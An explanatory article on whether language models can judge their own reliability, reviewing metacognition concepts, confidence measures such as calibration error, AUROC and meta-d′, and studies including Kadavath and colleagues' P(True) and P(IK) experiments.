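# Can AI systems judge their own reliability, and does scale help?

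## The claim that AI systems are passive and cannot judge themselves

Metacognition means assessing and regulating one's own processing. For example, a person uses it when they feel unsure of a phone number and look it up before dialling. The psychologist John Flavell introduced the term in the 1970s to describe human thought. Since about 2023, researchers have increasingly applied it to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

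Suppose someone asks a chatbot for the capital of Australia, and then for the title of an obscure nineteenth-century botanist's doctoral thesis. The chatbot correctly answers Canberra, then invents a thesis title, a university and a year. Both replies have the same assured tone, so a reader who does not already know the answers cannot tell from the wording which one to trust. Researchers call fluent false statements like the second reply hallucinations. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey of the field by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), cites experiments by Simhi and colleagues that consistently found hallucinations with high certainty across models and tasks.

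The botanist's thesis could have come about in at least two ways. The model's processing may not have differed between the two answers, so there was no doubt to express. Or it may have differed without affecting the wording. Some researchers favour the first explanation and argue more broadly that today's AI systems are passive. In their view, these systems produce output on request, cannot tell which of it is reliable, and will not gain that ability by growing larger.

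### How language models and agents work

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. It passes the tokens through many layers, each of which performs arithmetic with numbers, called parameters, that training has set. It then assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A program picks one token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. In *Imagining and building wise machines*, a 2026 opinion article, Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Melanie Mitchell, stress two features of this process. Within one run, no information passes back from later layers to earlier ones. The model also predicts one token ahead from the text so far, without any explicit plan, although they grant that some planning occurs, as when a model prepares a rhyme in a poem.

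The probabilities in this process measure how likely each token is to come next, not how likely the finished sentence is to be true, even if the two are related. Every token in the botanist's invented thesis title may have been a likely continuation of the one before it, because thesis titles tend to sound alike.

A base model is a model trained only to predict text. It continues whatever text it is given, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, as on an exam paper. Developers turn a base model into an assistant through post-training, in which they train it further on examples of good replies, on people's preferences between replies, or by reinforcement learning, where a training program rewards outputs that pass some test. Post-training affects the style of replies as well as their content, so a confident tone may be a habit learned at this stage and unrelated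 to whether a particular answer is right.

Post-training leads reasoning models to write out long intermediate steps before they answer. These steps become input for the text that follows, so a mistake on the third line is still available to the model when it writes the thirtieth. This complicates the point about layers, because information that cannot return to an earlier layer within a run can reach that layer in a later run through the text.

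An agent is a model in a loop with tools. A coding agent, for example, reads files, edits them, runs the tests and reads the results, and may repeat this hundreds of times. The harness, the program around the model, controls when the model runs and what text and tools it receives. Nowaczyk (2025), in *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, similarly separates the generative model, which supplies the policy (how to reason and which actions to propose), from the surrounding architecture, which validates, carries out, limits and records those actions. He concludes that reliability is primarily a property of the architecture. Whether or not he is right, "AI system" can mean either the model alone or the model with its harness, so the claim that AI systems never act without instruction could be true of one and false of the other.

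### The argument that self-assessment is missing

Golilarz, Penchala and Rahimi, computer scientists at the University of Alabama, make the claim in its strong form in *Bridging the Gap* (2025). They list seven capacities that they believe current AI lacks, each with a counterpart in biological cognition.

| Missing capacity | Biological counterpart | Consequence for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Self-monitoring | Evaluating confidence, noticing errors | Failures and hallucinations go undetected |
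| Metacognitive awareness | Tracking the limits of one's knowledge | No assessment of gaps in knowledge |
| Adaptive learning rules | Learning that varies with context | No rapid learning or adaptation during use |
| Goal restructuring | Shifting priorities with circumstances | Rigid pursuit of goals set from outside |
| Representation repair | Restructuring of memories | Damage to internal representations builds up |
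| Embodied feedback | Coupling of sensation and movement | No refinement through experience |
| Agency or initiative | Intrinsic motivation, exploration | Passive, reactive problem solving |

They define self-monitoring as a system detecting inconsistency, uncertainty or error while it produces its output, without outside oversight. They hold that neural networks have no mechanism for this. In their view, the networks give no internal signal of uncertainty and cannot separate reliable outputs from unreliable ones, which is why hallucinations are stated with unjustified confidence. People detect the errors afterwards, through evaluations outside the system.

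Metacognitive awareness concerns the limits of knowledge. Golilarz and colleagues say that transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, follow fixed computational pathways and never check whether what they have learned is adequate to the question. They conclude that a model cannot put more computation into a hard problem, ask for clarification, or recognise that it needs more information. Their last item is initiative. They say that AI systems do nothing until someone instructs them and have no motive of their own to reduce uncertainty or collect missing information.

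Scale here means the number of a model's parameters, the amount of its training data and the computation used to train it. The paper does not set out its argument about scale step by step, but it seems to run as follows. In brains, the seven capacities depend on organisation. Circuits in the prefrontal cortex evaluate confidence, and learning continues at several speeds throughout life. Current models have no corresponding parts. Their parameters stop changing when training ends, and their goals come from prompts and reward functions. A larger model has more parameters and training data but the same organisation, so it will be more capable but have the same gaps. The paper favours a new architecture modelled on the brain as the remedy.

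Golilarz and colleagues say they discuss the deficiencies "conceptually", and they report no measurements, but several of their premises are claims of fact. For example, whether a network gives an internal signal of uncertainty can be tested by examining networks, and they do not examine any. Their step from structure to function is also open to doubt, because training could produce something with the same effect as a confidence circuit even if nobody designed one into the model.

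In an earlier paper, *Reflective Artificial Intelligence*, Lewis and Sarkadi (2023) acknowledge this second possibility but are hardly more generous to existing systems, writing that reflection is "utterly missing from current mainstream AI". They compare what is missing to the daemon of Socrates, an inner voice that never proposed an action but sometimes held him back from one. Their example of a system without it is Amazon's recruiting tool, which learned from past hiring decisions and discriminated by gender in technical jobs. A human recruiter could have considered whether such decisions were fair, but the tool could not, so it had no chance of stopping or correcting itself.

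Lewis and Sarkadi attribute the lack of reflection to the structure of the networks. They see no capacity for it in a feed-forward network, where signals travel only from input to output. A generative adversarial network does have a loop, in which one network makes imitations, of faces for instance, and a second learns to spot them. Lewis and Sarkadi consider this the wrong kind of loop because both networks work at the same level, so the imitations improve but no theory of faces forms. They also describe two ways a system might come to have higher cognitive processes. It might have an explicit architecture for them, which the paper sketches, or they might emerge from complexity without a separate module. If they can emerge, the structure of a network is not enough to determine whether a system can reflect.

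This paper has two limits when applied to chatbots. Lewis and Sarkadi do not discuss language models, which take each token they generate as input for the next. Their notion of reflection is also much broader than detecting wrong answers, and includes social norms, ethical consequences and other people's minds.

Johnson and colleagues take a more moderate position. They grant that generative models have "rudimentary forms of metacognition", citing experiments in which models monitor and control some of their own internal activations when given feedback about them. Models can also sort mathematical problems by the procedure that solves them. On easier problems they can judge whether a step went in the right direction, and some can decide when to stop searching for a solution. But Johnson and colleagues also point out that models often hallucinate an answer instead of admitting ignorance, and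 that they have a poor grasp of their goals, their capabilities and the strength of their evidence.

The paper identifies a narrower weak link, perspectival metacognition, which is the set of skills a person uses to coordinate several points of view on a problem with no clear right answer. These skills include intellectual humility and deference to someone better informed. In one of the paper's examples, a leading cardiologist consults a junior colleague because the colleague has a fuller picture of the patient's history. Checking a calculation is also metacognition, but it is more tractable because there is a definite standard of correctness. Most existing tests of models measure confidence on tasks of this second kind, so a good result on them would not address the worry about perspectival metacognition.

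They have doubts about training as well as scale. Training usually rewards a model's outputs and not the reasoning behind them, so a model might learn to imitate a wise person's decisions without learning the strategies that produced them. They see possible solutions, such as training a model first to recognise when humility is appropriate and then to act on it. But they also suggest that perhaps no amount of training will bring current models to the human level, just as no amount of exposure to language will teach a squirrel to talk. This suggestion is tentative and rests largely on an analogy. They suspect that human metacognition is mainly a product of evolution and comes with the structure of the brain, so they infer that machines may also need a different structure. That is a reasonable conjecture, but it gives little guidance on how much training can improve current models.

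The wider literature is also divided. Liu and colleagues list some studies that find reflective behaviour in language models and others that find models are still far from judging confidence effectively. The disagreement is partly about definitions. Some researchers use "metacognition" for almost any revision of an answer, and others only for an assessment that draws on the model's internal representations, so two researchers can accept the same results and still disagree about whether models have it.

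### Monitoring and control

Psychology offers a more exact way to state the question. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, divide mental processes into two levels. The object level does the work, such as memorising a list of foreign words, and the meta-level contains a model of how that work is going. Monitoring carries information from the object level to the meta-level, which updates the model. Control carries instructions in the other direction, which can start an action, continue it or end it. They compare monitoring and control to the two ends of a telephone handset, one for listening and one for speaking. Speaking into a telephone tells the speaker nothing about the other end, and control likewise yields no information about the object level, so they treat monitoring as logically independent of control.

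On this account, a student learning vocabulary for a test first decides how well she needs to know each word. She then studies a word, judges how well she has learned it and compares that judgement with her standard. If it falls short, she keeps studying the word, perhaps with another method. Otherwise, she moves on to the next word. The judgement is monitoring, and the decision to continue or stop is control.

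Either monitoring or control can fail while the other works. In one experiment, Nelson and a colleague told college students to study each item until they were sure of recalling everything on a later test. The students later recalled 49 per cent. They presumably followed their rule for when to stop studying, but they greatly overestimated what they had learned. Nelson and Narens suggest that one reason for such errors is that people may judge an item while it is still in short-term memory, which is a poor guide to whether they will remember it later. People do monitor themselves, but not always accurately, so a model could monitor itself badly and still resemble them.

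The paper also describes the opposite failure, a hypothetical "spylike" mechanism that has information about a system but no control over it. Its example is a time traveller who can watch history but not change it. A language model would be like this if some internal state marked the botanist's thesis as doubtful without affecting the answer. An outside observer couldn't distinguish this model from one with no such state, but the two would need different remedies. The model without the state would need a source of information about its errors, while the model with it would need to use the information it already has when it answers.

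Some experimental evidence supports treating monitoring uncertainty and correcting decisions as separate abilities in people. In *The neural system of metacognition accompanying decision-making in the prefrontal cortex*, participants worked on Sudoku problems and a task with moving dots, and could revise their decisions. Those who were more sensitive to their own uncertainty on one task tended to be so on the other, with a consistency coefficient of 0.85, where 1 is perfect consistency. The change in their accuracy when they decided again was consistent within each task, but the coefficient across tasks was only 0.03. These abilities may be divided differently in language models, or not at all.

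Control depends on monitoring more than monitoring depends on control. *Negative emotion can be "more negative" for those with high metacognitive abilities* explains that, in human problem-solving, someone unaware of a gap in their knowledge has little chance of trying to fill it. Good control therefore cannot make up for absent monitoring, but imperfect monitoring may still be useful. Nelson and Narens treat people's reports about their own minds the way a specialist in optics treats a telescope, studying both what it shows correctly and how it distorts. They insist that a system can use such reports to guide itself despite their flaws.

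When a model writes "I am 90 per cent sure", researchers can check its record to see whether such answers are right nine times in ten (calibration) and whether its confidence is higher on its right answers than on its wrong ones (discrimination). A good score on either would establish only the monitoring half of metacognition. *Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance* (2026) criticises research on generative AI for often stopping there. It counts monitoring as metacognitive only if the system can use the result to evaluate or change what it is doing.

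### Five claims that evidence can test

Given this distinction, the view that AI systems are passive and cannot judge themselves divides into five claims, each of which needs a different kind of evidence.

1. No internal signal of error. Nothing in a model's processing distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones. This is what Golilarz and colleagues assert when they deny that networks signal uncertainty internally. The claim is false if an observer can predict from a model's internal state, better than chance, which of its answers are wrong. There is also a weaker version, on which a signal exists but the model cannot report it.

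2. No use of the signal. Whatever signal there may be, it does not change what the model does. The model answers where it could abstain (decline to answer, or say "I don't know"), look the matter up or ask the user. To test this, one has to compare the model's doubt with its conduct on the same questions.

3. No repair of errors. A model cannot find and correct its own mistakes unless something outside it shows that they are mistakes. Researchers call the ability in question intrinsic self-correction. *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (2026) gives the main reasons for doubt: a model that checks itself cannot detect errors that it makes consistently, and checking requires the same capabilities as answering. The same paper nevertheless expects AI to flag low-confidence outputs for human review, so one can deny repair and still allow for some monitoring. The representation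 repair in the Alabama list is something else again, since it concerns the upkeep of what a model has learned and not the revision of a particular answer.

4. No initiative. An AI system acts only on instruction. It does not seek out missing information, notice that a plan has stopped working, or take up and abandon goals for reasons of its own. The relevant evidence is the behaviour of agents on long tasks, and much depends on whether one credits the model or the harness with what happens there.

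5. No remedy from scale. Larger models will show the same deficiencies. Here one needs comparisons between models of different sizes, made separately for each of the other four claims. The phrase "scaling alone" also leaves room for two readings. On the stronger, size makes no difference to self-assessment. On the weaker, size helps but will never be enough without some change in training or architecture.

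The Alabama authors also find embodied feedback and adaptive learning rules missing, but these concern how a system learns, and none of the five claims depends on them. Some of the five could also be true while others are false. A model with no internal signal of error cannot use one, so the second claim follows from the first. The first does not follow from the second, because a model with an excellent signal might ignore it. An agent might show a great deal of initiative based on a bad estimate of its own progress. Scale could also improve one ability and leave another unchanged, so a larger model might have a more accurate internal signal of error and still make up thesis titles for obscure botanists.

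## How self-assessment is measured

To test whether a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones, researchers need to know whether each answer was correct and how confident the model was in it. Confidence here means a number or phrase that stands for the probability that the answer is correct. Researchers can obtain it in several ways, which can give different results for the same answer.

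### Four ways to obtain a confidence value

One way is to read the probabilities that the model assigned to the tokens of its own answer. Multiplying them together gives the probability of the whole answer, but the product shrinks with every extra token, so long answers would always look doubtful. Researchers therefore often average the logarithms of the probabilities:

log-probability score = (1/L) × Σ log p(token | all the text before it)

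where L is the number of tokens in the answer. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the product is 0.36, while the average corresponds to a typical token probability of 0.71. The botanist's invented thesis title could score well on this measure. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, accordingly describes the score as a measure of fluency, though one that can still carry information about correctness. It also requires access to token probabilities, which some companies do not release.

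Researchers can measure a model's confidence by asking the same question repeatedly and counting how often the answers agree, which requires only the model's text. If they ask for the capital of Australia ten times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and seven replies name Canberra, the confidence in Canberra is 0.7. This takes ten times as much computation as asking once, and someone has to decide which replies mean the same thing. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time still gets a confidence of 1.

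A researcher can also ask the model to state how sure it is, for example on a scale from 0 to 100. This works with any chatbot. But the stated number is generated text, so post-training can affect it just as it affects the tone of an answer.

A bet can measure a model's confidence without asking for it. Suppose a model gains one point for a right answer, loses three for a wrong one, and can withdraw its answer for zero points. If it has a probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is p − 3(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 0.75. A model that tries to maximise its score should therefore keep only the answers it considers more than 75 per cent likely to be right, and a researcher can narrow down its confidence by varying the penalty. Liu and colleagues describe game-like tests, inspired by research on animals, that also avoid self-reports. However, the result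 of a bet depends on how the model acts on its confidence (control) as well as how it judges its answer (monitoring). A model that keeps a bad answer may have misjudged it, or may have judged it correctly but handled the risk badly.

*Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) also lists methods in which a separate program estimates the confidence. This program may be a second model that reads the answers, or a probe, which is a small classifier trained on the first model's internal activations. These methods can show that information about errors exists, but not that the model itself can use it.

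### Calibration error, Brier score and AUROC

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, a researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that were right:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc_b − conf_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total number of answers, acc_b is the share of correct answers in the bin, and conf_b is the average confidence in that bin. An ECE of zero means perfect calibration.

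The Brier score skips the bins and compares each confidence value with the outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (c_i − y_i)²

where c_i is the confidence in answer i, and y_i is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower is better.

Psychologists call discrimination metacognitive sensitivity, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses that term for models too. The common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. To draw this curve, a researcher picks a confidence threshold and plots the share of right answers above it against the share of wrong answers above it, then repeats this for every possible threshold. The area under the curve equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half:

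AUROC = (pairs where the right answer has higher confidence + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs of one right and one wrong answer

A value of 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than chance.

Two imaginary models show how far these measures can diverge. Model A answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and reports 80 per cent confidence in every answer. Model B answers only 60 correctly. It reports 90 per cent confidence on 60 of the questions, of which it gets 54 right, and 15 per cent on the other 40, of which it gets 6 right.

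| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers out of 100 | 80 | 60 |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.16 | 0.105 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| Answers given if confidence must be at least 50% | 100 | 60 |
| Errors among those answers | 20 | 6 |

Both models are perfectly calibrated, because their confidence matches their accuracy in every bin. But A's confidence is the same for every answer, so every pair of a right and a wrong answer is a tie, and its AUROC is 0.5. B has 60 × 40 = 2,400 such pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 54 × 34 = 1,836 of them, and 528 are ties, which count as half, so its AUROC is (1,836 + 264) / 2,400 = 0.875.

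If each model answers only when its confidence is at least 50 per cent, A answers every question, getting 80 right and 20 wrong, while B answers 60, getting 54 right and 6 wrong. B is the better choice if one error does more harm than about 1.9 right answers do good, which is often true in medicine but probably not in brainstorming.

Real models show similar gains from selective answering. Cacioli tested four small models, with seven to nine billion parameters, on trivia and other factual questions. Keeping only the half of the trivia answers with the highest log-probability scores raised accuracy from 47.8 to 74.0 per cent for the base version of Llama-3-8B, and from 62.7 to 80.1 per cent for Gemma-2. Gemma-2 was still more accurate after selection, but mainly because it had started higher, as selecting by confidence improved its accuracy less than Llama's.

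The Brier score distinguishes A from B, but it also improves directly with accuracy. A model that gets 95 per cent of questions right and always gives 95 per cent as its confidence has a Brier score of 0.0475, much better than B's, even though its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check.

AUROC has a different weakness. A model can score well on it without assessing its answers at all. Xia and colleagues simulated 100,000 questions of varying difficulty, with ten answers to each. A confidence estimator that used only the question's difficulty had a calibration error of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. A chatbot could similarly learn that it usually answers questions about obscure botanists incorrectly and lower its confidence on all of them. This would help it decide when to abstain, but not which of two possible titles for a botanist's thesis is more likely to be correct.

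Xia and colleagues suggest checking whether confidence changes when the meaning of the answer changes. They compared ten ways of estimating confidence across eleven language models. Most methods gave similar values to answers with the same meaning, as they should, but were poor at giving different values to answers with different meanings. A good AUROC on a mixed set of questions is therefore weaker evidence of self-assessment than it looks.

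### Separating self-assessment from accuracy

AUROC tends to be higher for models that are better at the task, even when their confidence depends on the answer. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, explains why and can be used to correct for it.

Suppose a model has to decide whether sentences from film reviews are positive or negative. The theory assumes that each sentence produces some amount of evidence on a single scale, and that the model answers "positive" when the evidence is above a threshold. Positive sentences produce more evidence on average, but the amounts vary, so the two groups form overlapping bell curves. The distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations, is called d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). It measures how well the model can do the task:

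d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of positive sentences that the model calls positive, and the false-alarm rate is the share of negative sentences it calls positive. d′ is z(hit rate) minus z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. With a hit rate of 84 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 16 per cent, d′ is about 2.

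In this theory, confidence depends on how far the evidence lies from the threshold. When the curves are far apart, the few errors are mostly close to the threshold, so their low confidence makes them easy to identify. When the curves overlap heavily, right and wrong answers lie at similar distances from the threshold. An ideal observer uses all its evidence when it rates its confidence. If its threshold is halfway between two equally wide curves, its AUROC is about 0.66 when d′ is 1 and about 0.90 when d′ is 3. Its self-assessment is perfect in both cases, and only its ability at the task differs. A larger model could therefore have a higher AUROC without being any better at monitoring itself.

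Meta-d′ corrects for this by working backwards from the confidence ratings. It is the d′ that an ideal observer would need in order to produce the ratings that the model actually gave to its right and wrong answers. Since meta-d′ and d′ have the same units, researchers can divide one by the other:

M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′

An M-ratio of 1 means that the model's confidence reflects all the evidence behind its decisions. A ratio below 1 means that some of that evidence has been lost, and at 0 the confidence carries no information about correctness. The ratio can exceed 1 if the model gains information after answering. Meta-d′ is also meant to be unaffected by a general tendency to give high or low confidence ratings. Fleming and Lau (2014) point out in *How to measure metacognition* that this tendency can distort a simple correlation between confidence and accuracy.

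*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) applied this method to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. In three separate tasks, each model judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had removed a "the" from it. The model also rated its confidence from 1 to 5. The first task used 20,000 sentences, and the other two used 10,000 each.

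The M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, so every model's confidence ratings contained a good deal of information about its errors, but less than its performance on the task would allow. This is evidence that models can partly distinguish reliable outputs from unreliable ones, at least on short tasks with two options.

Servajean and Servajean's results also show how much accuracy affects AUROC. Across models and tasks, AUROC and d′ had a rank correlation of 0.9. For both GPT-5 and DeepSeek, AUROC differed significantly between tasks, following d′, but the M-ratio did not. Judging by AUROC alone, one would conclude that these models assess their own reliability better on some tasks than on others, when the main difference is that those tasks are easier for them. In one comparison, the two measures gave opposite results. Mistral on speech versus writing had a higher M-ratio than DeepSeek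 on positive versus negative sentences, but a lower AUROC. They chose this comparison to illustrate the problem, and it changes both the model and the task. When they compared models on the same task, AUROC and the M-ratio mostly agreed.

The same theory provides a measure of control. The position of the threshold, called the criterion, is

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

and it is zero when the model favours neither answer. In a second experiment, Servajean and Servajean told the models that one of the two answers carried a high risk. A cautious decision-maker would then require more evidence before giving that answer. GPT-5 moved its criterion in the cautious direction on all three tasks, to more than 0.6 away from zero. The other two models also did so in most cases, though some of the shifts were too small to be clear.

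A model could produce such a shift by switching some of its answers at random, but this would reduce its d′. In 23 of 27 comparisons, d′ did not clearly change, which suggests that the models mostly switched the answers they had the least evidence for. GPT-5 was a partial exception, since its d′ on the missing-word task changed by up to 41 per cent. The models were told about the risk, so the experiment does not show whether they would look for risks themselves.

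*Measuring metacognitive performance*, a study of human participants and simulations, found that the M-ratio still depends somewhat on task performance and that the same person can get quite different ratios on two occasions. But Rahnev (2025) tested many alternatives in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* and found none that clearly outperformed it. All the measures he tested that didn't correct for task performance depended strongly on it.

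### The choice of confidence scale

When a model states its confidence as a number, the rating scale affects the result. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to answer questions on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions, and to rate their confidence on different scales. On the usual scale from 0 to 100, each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and its three most common values made up at least 78 per cent of its ratings.

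| Model | Most frequent rating on 0–100 | Share of the top three ratings | M-ratio, 0–100 | M-ratio, 0–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 (42% of answers) | 85% | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 90 (36%) | 78% | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 (51%) | 89% | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| LLaMA-4-Scout | 90 (39%) | 82% | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 (68%) | 92% | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 (56%) | 90% | 0.62 | 0.68 |

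The most common confidence values were often too high. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 on 68 per cent of questions and was right on 79 per cent of those. This gap alone would produce a calibration error of about 0.14, and the model's total was 0.15. Clustering around a few values also makes ECE unreliable, because most bins are empty or nearly empty and a small change in the number of bins can move a large group of answers from one bin to another.

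A scale from 0 to 20 improved results for every model. GPT-5.2's M-ratio rose from 0.92 to 0.95, and most of the others gained more. Coarser scales did not help further. GPT-5.2's M-ratio was 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 10 and 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 5.

Dai and Wang also tried unusual ranges to test whether the models were using the scale or repeating familiar numbers. On a scale from 0 to 73, 77 per cent of GPT-5.2's ratings were still multiples of five. On a scale from 60 to 100, the models kept their ratings near the top instead of spreading them over the new range, and GPT-5.2's M-ratio fell to 0.69. A person who understood the instruction would have treated 60 as "no confidence". The models' stated confidence therefore seems to be partly habit, and an experiment with a badly chosen scale could underestimate what a model can report.

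Dai and Wang calculated both d′ and meta-d′ from the confidence ratings, and their questions had four or more options or required a written solution. Their M-ratios are therefore not directly comparable with those of Servajean and Servajean. The clustering does not depend on this calculation.

### Why open-ended answers are difficult

Meta-d′ assumes that a task has two categories and that the evidence for each follows a bell curve on a single scale, usually with equal widths. A model asked for the title of a botanist's thesis can give countless different answers, so there is no threshold between two categories and no obvious way to calculate a hit rate or a false-alarm rate.

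Researchers sometimes get around this by treating "right" and "wrong" as the two categories. Then d′ measures how well some score, such as log-probability, separates right answers from wrong ones. But meta-d′ is supposed to measure how well confidence separates them. If log-probability also serves as the confidence, d′ and meta-d′ measure the same separation, and their ratio should be close to 1 however good or bad the model's self-assessment is.

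In an earlier version of *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli reported that AUROC and the M-ratio ranked four models in opposite orders. Mistral-7B had the highest AUROC (0.861) and the lowest M-ratio (0.852), while Gemma-2 had the lowest AUROC (0.752) and tied for the highest M-ratio (1.048). The survey by Liu and colleagues cites this reversal as a reason to look beyond AUROC. The result no longer holds, because the M-ratio is undefined for open-ended questions and Cacioli has stopped using it for these data.

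The revised paper uses meta-I2r, a measure from information theory. It measures how much knowing the model's confidence reduces the uncertainty about whether an answer is right, as a share of that uncertainty. Meta-I2r doesn't require a two-category decision, and it ranked the four models in the same order as AUROC on both sets of questions. The clearest remaining example of a reversal therefore comes from Servajean and Servajean, whose tasks had two categories.

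A related experiment gives another reason to distrust the ratio on open-ended questions. In *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, Cacioli (2026) ran Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same 3,000 trivia questions in two number formats, one of which stored the parameters less precisely to save memory. Of the four subjects, the arts had the lowest M-ratio in the compressed format (0.61) and the highest in the more precise one (1.54). The AUROC ranking was the same in both formats, with the arts first and science last. The M-ratio divides by d′, which was below 1 in every case, and dividing by a small and uncertain number can produce large swings. Cacioli had earlier used the ratio to decide that the model needed confidence training on science, and the training did not improve its meta-d′ there.

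For open-ended questions, AUROC or meta-I2r is the safer choice, preferably reported with accuracy so that readers can judge how much of a difference between models comes from ability at the task. Both measures depend on correct marking, because a model that is justifiably sure of a right answer will look overconfident if that answer is marked wrong. Cacioli's original scoring program penalised the wordiest model by rejecting right answers in unexpected phrasing. Correcting this largely removed an apparent tendency for more accurate models to have less informative confidence. Even then, a human check showed that 18.4 per cent of the answers still marked wrong were right.

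## Internal signals of error, and whether models can report them

Golilarz and colleagues say that neural networks give no internal signal of uncertainty. If so, nobody should be able to predict a model's errors from its processing better than by guessing. Even before looking at experiments, we have a reason to doubt this, because standard base-model training penalises overconfidence.

### Why prediction training favours honest probabilities

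During training, a program checks which token came next in a text and computes a loss of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave that token. The loss is 0.11 for a probability of 0.9 and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. The program then adjusts the parameters to lower the average loss.

Suppose the text consists of exam papers with two options per question. For some kind of question, the model can tell only that the answer is B 70 per cent of the time. If it gives B a probability of p, its average loss on these questions is

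L(p) = −0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p)

The loss is lowest at p = 0.7, where it equals 0.61. Raising the probability to 0.99 would more than double the loss, to 1.39, because of the 30 per cent of cases where the answer is A. Lowering it to 0.5 would increase the loss to 0.69. For any other frequency, the loss is likewise lowest when the probability equals that frequency, so training favours probabilities that match how often each token follows.

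If most web pages repeat a misconception, a model whose probabilities match its training data will give that misconception a high probability. The argument assumes that training has come close to the lowest possible loss and that the input resembles the training data. It also applies only to single tokens, while most answers are longer and can be worded in many ways. A model may split its probability between "Washington" and "George Washington" without being uncertain about who the first president was.

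### Kadavath's test of self-knowledge

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) tested when the probabilities that language models assign to their answers match how often those answers are right. They used models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, most of them base models, and gave them multiple-choice questions with lettered options, so that each answer was a single token. In this format, the largest models' probabilities closely matched their accuracy.

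The format mattered a great deal. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" lowered both accuracy and calibration, and even the 52-billion-parameter model chose the new option too rarely. A model can pick the best of several listed answers just by comparing them, but to reject them all it has to judge each one on its own.

Post-training also disturbed calibration. A version of the model trained by reinforcement learning to be helpful and harmless looked badly overconfident, but dividing its scores for the options by 2.5 before converting them to probabilities largely fixed this on three tests. With two options, that adjustment lowers a probability of 0.98 to 0.83. Because the adjustment changes the level of confidence but not the order of the answers, its success suggests that the training had exaggerated the signal rather than erased it. Kadavath and colleagues warn that more intensive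 reinforcement learning might disturb calibration in ways that such an adjustment cannot correct.

They then asked the models to judge their own answers. A model first answered a question, then saw the question again with its answer and had to say whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability it gave to option A. This avoids the problem of wording, because the judgement is a single token however long the answer is.

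With 20 worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was reasonably well calibrated. Answers that the largest model rated above 0.5 were right far more often than its answers overall. Without examples, most ratings were close to 0.5. Models also found their own answers harder to judge than options written by people. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers may lie close to its boundary between valid and invalid answers. Showing the model five of its sampled answers before asking about one of them helped, but more for short answers than for code and mathematical solutions.

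P(IK), the probability that "I know", applies to a question rather than to a particular answer. To train a model to estimate it, the researchers sampled 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". They added an output to the model for this estimate and trained the whole model on these labels.

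| Test questions | AUROC after training on trivia only | AUROC after training on all tasks except school mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Completing a story | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| School mathematics | 0.624 | 0.752 |

On all the other tasks, the model trained only on trivia could distinguish questions it would get right from those it would get wrong, but only weakly on three of them. It was often poorly calibrated on new tasks, usually because it was underconfident.

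P(IK) also changed when the model was given new information. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the largest model estimated an 18 per cent chance that it knew the answer. The estimate rose to 78 per cent when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame was placed before the question, although the model had not been trained to take sources into account.

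These results might still reflect how hard a question is for everyone. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models with the same architecture but different training text, using the 650 trivia questions that only model A had answered correctly and the 826 that only model B had. A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on its own questions and 0.408 on B's. B's was 0.477 on its own questions and 0.409 on A's. So P(IK) contains some information about the particular model, but a difference of about six percentage points is small compared with how well P(IK) works overall. Much of that performance probably comes from detecting how hard questions are in general.

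The researchers retrained the whole model to produce P(IK), so P(IK) shows what a model can learn to report about itself rather than what an unaltered model can already report. P(True) needed no such training, and it is enough to refute the claim that nothing in a model's processing distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

### Which errors each signal misses

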